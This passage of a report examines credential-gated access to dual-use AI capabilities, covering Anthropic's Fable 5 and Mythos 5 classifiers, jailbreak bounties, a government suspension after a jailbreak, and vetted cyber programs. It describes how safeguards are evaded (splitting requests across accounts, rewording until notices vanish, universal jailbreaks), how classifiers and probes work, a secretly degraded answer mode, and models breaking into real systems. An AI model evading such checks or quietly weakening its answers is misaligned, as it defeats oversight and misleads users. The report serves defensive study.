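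This evidence supports part of Wybitul's idea. Sun and colleagues' possible remedies include reliably linking accounts to a person and making new identities harder to get, and an identity check helps with both. But the framework checks only people who want a restricted category, so anonymous accounts can still collect pieces of information outside those categories. It also judges each answer separately, so a student with a verified identity could collect many moderate-risk answers that are more dangerous together, unless the developer also monitored each person's history. Several verified people could also pool their answers. The study used constructed traffic, so it shows how hard such attacks are to stop but not how often they happen.

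### How Google DeepMind would configure the checks

The safety strategy that Shah and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in April 2025 includes a similar design and describes user review in more detail. The developer would decide which uses justify access to a dual-use capability, and applicants would submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit protocols for dual-use research to a review body. The statement would provide some of the information about purpose that a certificate lacks.

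The review of the person is modeled on banking, where US law requires banks to form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. An AI developer could ask for government identification, check the applicant's name against lists of known terrorists and look at the applicant's past queries. Because applicants can lie, the developer would continue after approval to check whether their queries fit the stated purpose, and would watch for sudden jumps in use or a change in the account's ownership.

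Banks have also faced splitting. They must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by dividing large sums across days or accounts, until lawmakers made it a crime to do so. Shah and colleagues conclude from this that developers should penalize attempts to evade monitoring. The comparison is limited because a bank can add up payments, but there is no obvious way to add up a series of harmless-looking questions.

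To enforce the decisions, Shah and colleagues describe two versions of a model, one with the dual-use capability and one without. In the first arrangement, the public gets the version without it, and approved users reach the full version through a separate, secured connection. In the second, many more people use the full version, and the system checks permissions only when it detects that someone is trying to reach the sensitive capability, so most users would never meet a check. Shah and colleagues add that this check sits on top of refusal training, so a simple jailbreak would not get past it. However, a request that the detector misses goes to a model with the full capability. The first arrangement avoids that weakness to the extent that the developer has really removed the capability from the public version.

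Shah and colleagues also suggest staged deployment, in which the developer first releases a weaker version, such as one that cannot use tools, then looks for misuse and tests the safeguards before releasing the full version. This would be one way to get the evidence that Wybitul's proposal lacks. Shah and colleagues offer no results of their own, and describe access control for AI as an emerging area with many unexplored options.

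### Limits that no credential can lift

Siddiqui and colleagues want some limits to apply no matter who is asking. For example, they would bar models in every context from giving detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. They distrust context because attackers have often exploited it, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. They conclude that security needs absolute prohibitions as a backstop for when a model's judgment fails.

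That argument is strong against a model that relies on users' descriptions of themselves. It is weaker against Wybitul's framework, because nobody can produce a biosafety certificate by typing a story. But someone with a stolen certificate, or with a genuine one and bad intentions, also misleads the system, and only an absolute bar would still apply to them. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, however, that dual-use knowledge makes absolute limits hard to define without losing what legitimate users need. An absolute rule removes the risk of trusting the wrong person, but it still needs a way to recognize forbidden answers and can misclassify them.

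The two positions can be combined, because a permission table can include a category of requests that no credential unlocks, and Wybitul's proposal covers gray-zone requests, not clearly harmful ones. The remaining dispute is about where the gray zone ends. An absolute bar is easiest to defend where a single mistake could be catastrophic and very few people have a legitimate need for the answer, as with making pathogens more lethal. It is harder to defend for questions about viral surface proteins, because it would shut out a whole profession.

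### Privacy, borrowed credentials and unequal access

A system that ties real names to questions creates a record of what individual researchers are working on. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use its models while protecting their privacy. These measures only partly address the risks, because an audit trail deters misuse only if somebody can trace it to a person. Developers can at least collect less data. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, criticizes the common practice of demanding the strongest identification from everyone at sign-up, which gathers unnecessary data and excludes people who never needed to meet that standard. Kurz proposes letting people start with little more than a contact address and prove more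 about their identity only when a particular action requires it, though this design is also untested. It fits Wybitul's categories well, since most content would need no check.

Wybitul addresses forged and borrowed credentials only in general terms, saying that developers can make verification strict enough to deter most adversaries. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes privileged access to AI for cyber defenders, would have users log in with physical security keys. Their access would need regular renewal or would end when they finished a stated job. Organizations are a further problem because many people may share one institution's good name. Kurz would cap the trust placed in an organization at the level established for the individuals who answer for it. These measures make a stolen password or a borrowed affiliation less useful, but none of them stops a certified virologist from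 passing an answer to someone else. The developer cannot recall that answer, just as it cannot recall published weights.

Researchers in countries without recognized certificates could be refused even if they are fully qualified. Wybitul proposes that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve these researchers manually. Manual approval is reasonable for small numbers, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which also recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, warns that human review can become perfunctory. Kurz would let notaries, public officials or other trusted services confirm a person's identity where no suitable state scheme exists. This would help verify identity, but a notary cannot certify that someone handles pathogens safely.

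Governments can also override a developer's decisions about who is trustworthy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the June 2026 restrictions on access to advanced AI punished allied countries indiscriminately. It urges governments to publish their criteria and to encourage developers to build schemes that preserve access for allied cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders when general access closes.

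This system gives a great deal of power to whoever draws up the permission table. Shevlane anticipated this objection and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubted that publishing models would distribute power more fairly, because users would be free to use the technology but have no say in how others use it. Wybitul hopes the framework will give regulators more precise tools, but leaves developers to choose the categories and credentials, with advice from experts in each field.

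## One model released as two products: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Wybitul's framework was only a proposal in 2025. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic brought a simpler version of the idea to market by releasing one model under two names. It sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safety classifiers around it, and offers Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users with some of those classifiers lifted. The two products differ only in the system layer around the model, so Fable's weights contain everything about software exploits and viruses that Mythos's do.

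In April, Anthropic gave its previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Most customers want a model like this for other work, such as programming or financial analysis, and the split release let them have it sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

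### What each group of users can reach

Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Glasswing partners receive Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. At launch, Anthropic also planned a program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cybersecurity ones. Each group would have a different set of capabilities, in line with the principle of least privilege.

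These profiles are much coarser than Wybitul's permission table, because Anthropic launched with one switch for all of biology and chemistry. The design is closer to Shah and colleagues' proposal to check permissions only when the system detects a sensitive request. Both have the same weakness, which is that a sensitive request that the system misses reaches the full model.

### The path of one request

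Suppose that in June 2026 the vaccine designer asks Fable 5 which features of a viral surface protein human antibodies recognize. Classifiers check both her request and the answer as Fable generates it. The biology classifier, which at launch fired on almost every biology question, fires on hers. Fable stops, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next-most-capable model, answers instead, and she sees a notice of the switch. Developers using Fable through its API at first got a refusal instead of a substitute answer, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

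Anthropic stores the exchange for 30 days, as it does with all traffic on models of this class, whether or not a classifier fired. It says that it then deletes the data in almost all cases, does not train on it, and logs every time an employee looks at it. Business customers lost privacy because, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out, the rule overrides earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. But the stored data lets investigators look for attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier judging one exchange at a time cannot detect. They still have to work out which accounts belong together, which the monitors in Sun and colleagues' tests failed to do.

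When the classifier flags a legitimate request, the user still gets a competent answer from a weaker model, so the developer can set the classifier more cautiously. But the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model. Anthropic argues that the fallback model has less biological ability and so cannot help a malicious user as much. That has to be checked again each time the fallback model changes, as it did within two months, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

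Notifying the user also has a drawback, because an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic first tried to avoid this for one subject, the development of frontier language models. The system card, the safety documentation published with the model, said that Fable would become less helpful on that subject without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Customers were furious, and within 48 hours the company promised to make these interventions visible as well. It explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower because nobody can probe them, and that visible ones would cause more false alarms.

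thezvi accepts this reasoning but thinks the original choice was clearly wrong. If a model may be weakening its answers in secret, anyone who gets a strange answer has reason to suspect sabotage, and far more people will worry about it than the safeguard ever touches. The argument is persuasive, since a user who sees a notice can appeal or use another model, while a user who sees nothing may rely on a bad answer.

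### How often the fallback fires, and what it stops

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. Fable's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

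As with Wybitul's estimates, the average understates the burden on particular professions. A virologist would have seen a fallback for most questions about her work. thezvi defends the wide margin by pointing out that the realistic alternative was Opus for every request, not Fable without restrictions. This is fair, but it also means that the virologist gained almost nothing from the new model in her own field.

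With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber skills. For these tests, the company set the system to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the result shows that the classifiers recognize ordinary attack tasks, but not how well they withstand a determined opponent. An outside partner sent Fable harmful single requests, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The outside organizations that tested long tasks didn't find one either, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow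 and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

The published biology results mainly show why Anthropic blocked so much. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of the harmless viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models without any training for the task. In another exercise, which thezvi quotes from the system card, teams of two biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a project in 16 hours. Experts estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams of specialists. The ranking could easily be chance with so few teams, but the time saved is large and would help someone planning an attack as much as someone planning a treatment.

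### How the classifiers work and how well they hold

Anthropic has published research on earlier, narrower versions of these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for each category, software translates and rewords them, and the classifiers learn from the results. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the answer as it is generated, estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the text if the estimate passes a threshold.

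To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, but nine answered more than six at that level. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

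The researchers then built a lighter version to block information about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It stopped over 95% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. But the bounty participants never attacked this version, so the impressive result against human attackers and the tolerable refusal rate come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues also report that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, much as biologists later found with Fable in their own field.

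The researchers argue that a partial defense can prevent most of the harm, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers call their model illustrative, and assuming independence favors the defense, because an attacker can retry a failed step, look it up elsewhere, or find a method that works on several steps at once.

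Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system stronger and much cheaper. Their first change was to judge each answer together with the question that prompted it, because some answers look harmless on their own. This was more robust but cost half as much again. They then put a cheap screen in front, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the expensive classifier. In the final version, the screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes an answer:

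probability of harm = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

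The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
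| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a full check | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a full check | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less computation, but it is less certain that it is more robust. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found between three and four in the same number of attempts, so luck may account for part of the difference. The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which figure is used for the older design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but when they measured a system of the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%.

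Results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that got past an earlier system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that a skilled attacker could find a method that lowers the score less.

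These refusal rates are far below Fable's, even allowing for one being measured per request and the other per session. The research systems blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons, while Fable's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry and a large part of cybersecurity. Over-blocking therefore depends at least as much on where the developer draws the boundary as on how good the classifier is.

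### Narrowing the biology classifier

Because the boundary comes from a written constitution, Anthropic could move it without retraining Fable. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had worked with internal and external experts to rewrite the biology rules so that they described harmless uses in detail. It produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

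In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% compared with the launch version. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses using Fable for clinical tasks. Anthropic did not give the share of all sessions that now fall back, and readers can't calculate it from the launch figure because that figure combined biology with the other subjects.

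The revision would have changed little for the vaccine designer. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The revision removed mistakes on plainly harmless questions, but it could not settle cases where the same answer could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. For those, Anthropic points to vetting the researcher.

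### The government order of June 2026

On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both products for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

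Neither Wybitul's categories nor Anthropic's classifiers account for this weakness of access control. A system can enforce a rule about people only if it has recorded the relevant fact about them, and Anthropic's accounts did not record citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they now need controls that establish users' nationality. Recording nationality would allow a narrower response to a similar order, but would mean collecting more personal data from every user.

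The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

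The dispute was about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, not whether it worked. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, came to a similar one. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He added that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis.

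Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and transparent process. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, partly blamed the company. He said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had created a cyber weapon. This criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had justified the restrictions on Mythos by describing how dangerous it was, and an official who believed that would take any hole in Fable's safeguards seriously.

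Anthropic had given the older Mythos Preview to about 200 organizations, and some of them kept it after the shutdown, including the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access. The export rule caused this difference, not a judgment about who could use the model safely.

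### How the restrictions ended, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days. This order suggests that officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted classifiers.

The same day, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to about 20 customers approved by the administration, which had requested the limit. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks.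 It also said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, as objecting that there was "No law. No process. No oversight" when appointees decided access company by company.

The government lifted the controls on both Claude models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce dropped its license requirement once Anthropic had agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

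Anthropic had also trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, programmers are putting up with these extra false alarms for little security benefit.

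Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first. A common scale would have let the two sides argue about specific claims, but it would not have prevented the dispute, because someone still has to assign the scores.

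OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), classifiers monitor Sol's activations while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer, and other systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose prompts are blocked can choose to retry them on a less capable model, whereas Fable switches automatically. Callahan reports in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that the UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

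OpenAI's Sol was less restrictive on biology than Fable was at launch. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Sol during its limited release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol answered 99% of safe questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Fable at launch refused nearly all biology questions, including harmless ones, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

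### Misuse in the first months

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on criminals, spies and others who had tried to misuse its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, which concerned illicit distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is consistent with the classifiers and vetting having worked, but it is weak evidence that they did.

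Fable had been on the market for only about nine weeks of that period, from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1. Mythos Preview had been in use since April, but only by vetted organizations. Fable also had relatively few users, as thezvi (2026) mentions in passing in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report can include only what Anthropic detected. The company says its case studies are the most notable ones, not a typical sample, and WDBO, a US broadcaster, notes that the company cautions it cannot claim its models do no harm. However, the 30-day retention rule gives investigators more data about these models than about others, so misuse of them should be somewhat easier to find. Because the report covers people misusing Claude, it omits the incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in which the models themselves broke into real computer systems.

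In the cases that did occur, attackers did serious damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Fable's blocked requests go to an Opus model. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, automated much of its work with Claude and targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military. For about three weeks, criminals used an API key stolen from one victim to attack others. If weaker models are enough for such operations, attackers have little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers, and they may be absent from Fable as much because other models are easier to use as because its safeguards work. The fallback limits how much a malicious user gains from Fable's extra ability, but that user can still do whatever the weaker model allows.

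In another example from the report, which illustrates the dual-use dilemma, someone asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to study mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic commented that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous. Under the August rules, Fable would presumably have passed this request to Opus 5 because it concerns virology, whether or not it came from a vaccine laboratory.

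Anthropic has kept the two-product design. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), it released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 with adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses, and continued to restrict Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In November both products moved to version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that Fable now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than version 5.1. The lower price is likely to bring more customers, and therefore more attempts to get past the classifiers. The September report covers an earlier period, so it does not include these attempts.

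## Vetted access for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Fable's classifiers block most cybersecurity work, so a professional who needs the model's full ability must get Anthropic's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programs, in which they verify security professionals' identities and then loosen the safeguards on their accounts. These programs are the closest thing in commercial use to Wybitul's framework, although the companies sort users into a few tiers rather than matching each answer to a credential.

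### From a list of partners to an application form

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with organizations it chose. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organizations also had access. The partners and other organizations used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic.

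On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, for a total of about 200. It chose organizations based on what they protect. For most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Early results suggest the access was valuable. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Independent reviewers checked 1,752 serious flaws that Mythos had flagged in open-source projects and confirmed over 90% of them. But people can't write and distribute patches as fast as the model finds flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

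A hand-picked list also could not grow to include the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools. The company's Cyber Verification Program, which also started in April, took applications but covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. On October 6, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest.

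OpenAI developed its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in parallel. On April 30, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and a more permissive model for a small group protecting critical infrastructure. In August, OpenAI turned the two upper levels into tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

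### What each tier allows and requires

Some of the work in these programs is purely defensive, such as analyzing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Other work imitates an attacker. Penetration testers attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and red teams simulate attacks on an organization's defenses as a whole.

The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, with OpenAI's rules for Daybreak as of November. A dash means OpenAI's program page gives no figure. "Phishing-resistant" describes a login that a fake website cannot capture, such as one that uses a physical security key.

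| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | Anthropic: Specialized Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations | Organizations, and adults with a paid plan | Businesses and enterprises |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also proof of a testing record, such as an accreditation | Also authority to test critical systems, and examples of work that Red Team Access blocks | Identity check for individuals; details of the organization and its defensive work | Separate approval with stronger verification |
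| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 | – | – |
| Account security | Multi-factor login; new API keys every seven days; stricter from December 15 | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks | Same, plus single sign-on and malware protection | Physical security key for individuals; separate rules for organizations | Extra access controls; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
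| Data retention | Yes, unless the organization has an exemption | Same | Same | Yes, unless the customer has a separate agreement | Same |
| Review time | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently longer | No target | – | – |
| Forbidden to all | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, requests with stated malicious intent | Same | Same | Malicious or unauthorized intrusion; passing access to third parties | Same |

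Anthropic gives all three tiers the same models and changes the safeguards around them. OpenAI also changes which models a tier can use freely. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a Blue user has to choose between the newest model and the one that refuses least. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red access.

OpenAI forbids activities based on permission and intent, so the same attack can be allowed on one system and forbidden on another. Most of Anthropic's bans instead apply to an outcome, such as physical damage, even if the system's owner agrees to it. These bans resemble the absolute limits that Siddiqui and colleagues want. The ban on stated malicious intent is weaker, because a malicious user can leave that intent unstated.

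Both companies apply least privilege inside the customer's organization. On most Anthropic products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns a tier to a particular role or workspace, and Anthropic advises companies not to give access to employees who do no security work. At OpenAI, an approved user of the Codex coding tool has to switch Daybreak on, or the standard safeguards apply to their requests. Anthropic's Team plan for small groups is an exception because it cannot separate users, so everyone on the plan gets Defense Access. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to users approved for cybersecurity, so a penetration tester could not get help with virology.

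### Lifting the filters and retraining the model

OpenAI has two ways to make a model more permissive. It can lift the external filters that screen requests, as in Daybreak Blue. It can also retrain the model to refuse less, which produces a separate set of weights, as with the Cyber models in Daybreak Red.

To compare the two, OpenAI wrote a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model carries out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one exploit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

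| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Retraining changed the rate far more than lifting the filters did. Lifting the filters raised it by only half a percentage point, because Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests. The filters may still be useful, since they could catch a request after a jailbreak had bypassed the model's own refusal.

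The test covers only the most sensitive work, so it greatly understates what Blue offers ordinary defenders. In an example from OpenAI's May announcement, the standard GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration exploit for a flaw that was already public. Defenders use such exploits to check that a patch works. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit but refused a follow-up request to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with that request.

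A high completion rate also doesn't show that the answers are good. On OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. On a harder exploit test, Sol did best within the usual limit of 300 turns. The two models are much closer in ability than their completion rates of 1.5% and 95.0% suggest, and most of the gap is in their willingness to answer.

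The test does not measure how often a model refuses defenders' requests in a normal working day, how much misuse vetting prevents, or whether a model can tell an authorized tester from a criminal. A model that completed every request would score 100%, whoever was asking.

The results indicate that someone who took over a Blue account would still face Sol's own refusals and would need a jailbreak for the most dangerous requests. Someone who took over a Red account would face very few refusals, so nearly all the protection would have to come from the checks on the account and from monitoring. Retraining also creates a set of weights that would be more dangerous if stolen than the ordinary model's.

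### How a small testing firm would apply to Anthropic

Suppose an eight-person company tests clients' websites for weaknesses, and Claude keeps blocking its work. Anthropic's Defense Access does not cover penetration testing, so the company needs Red Team Access, which requires an Enterprise account or an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's developer service. An owner or administrator of that account must submit one application for the whole company.

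The applicant proves their identity with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and gives the company's legal name, address and registration number. The company then has to show that it does security work. An established firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a recognized testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

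If the small company has none of these, it must instead supply a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The company must also attest that it meets the security conditions in the table, including background checks.

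Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand is slowing reviews. A company that qualifies for Defense Access gets that tier while it waits. If Anthropic rejects the application, the company can reapply after seven days.

Approval for Red Team Access would still not let the company work for its clients, because each tier covers only an organization's own systems. For client work, it has to apply again to run a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and review everything the client receives. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The second review takes about another week, so the company would wait about three weeks in total if the reviews run one after the other and both meet their target times. Anthropic can remove the company from the program if it starts client work before this second approval.

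Finally, the administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the testers named in the application and turns off API keys there. Every account administrator counts toward the 75-user limit, and exceeding it suspends access in every workspace.

These checks give good evidence that the company exists, has competent staff and has had real clients. They also make it harder to set up a front company, which would need a history and named people who could be traced. But the evidence is about past work, and nobody at Anthropic checks whether the owner of the next website the company tests has agreed to it. Under the rules, in-house red teams are asked to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. For an outside firm, the nearest equivalent is a contract or reference from a previous job.

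### Stolen accounts and keys

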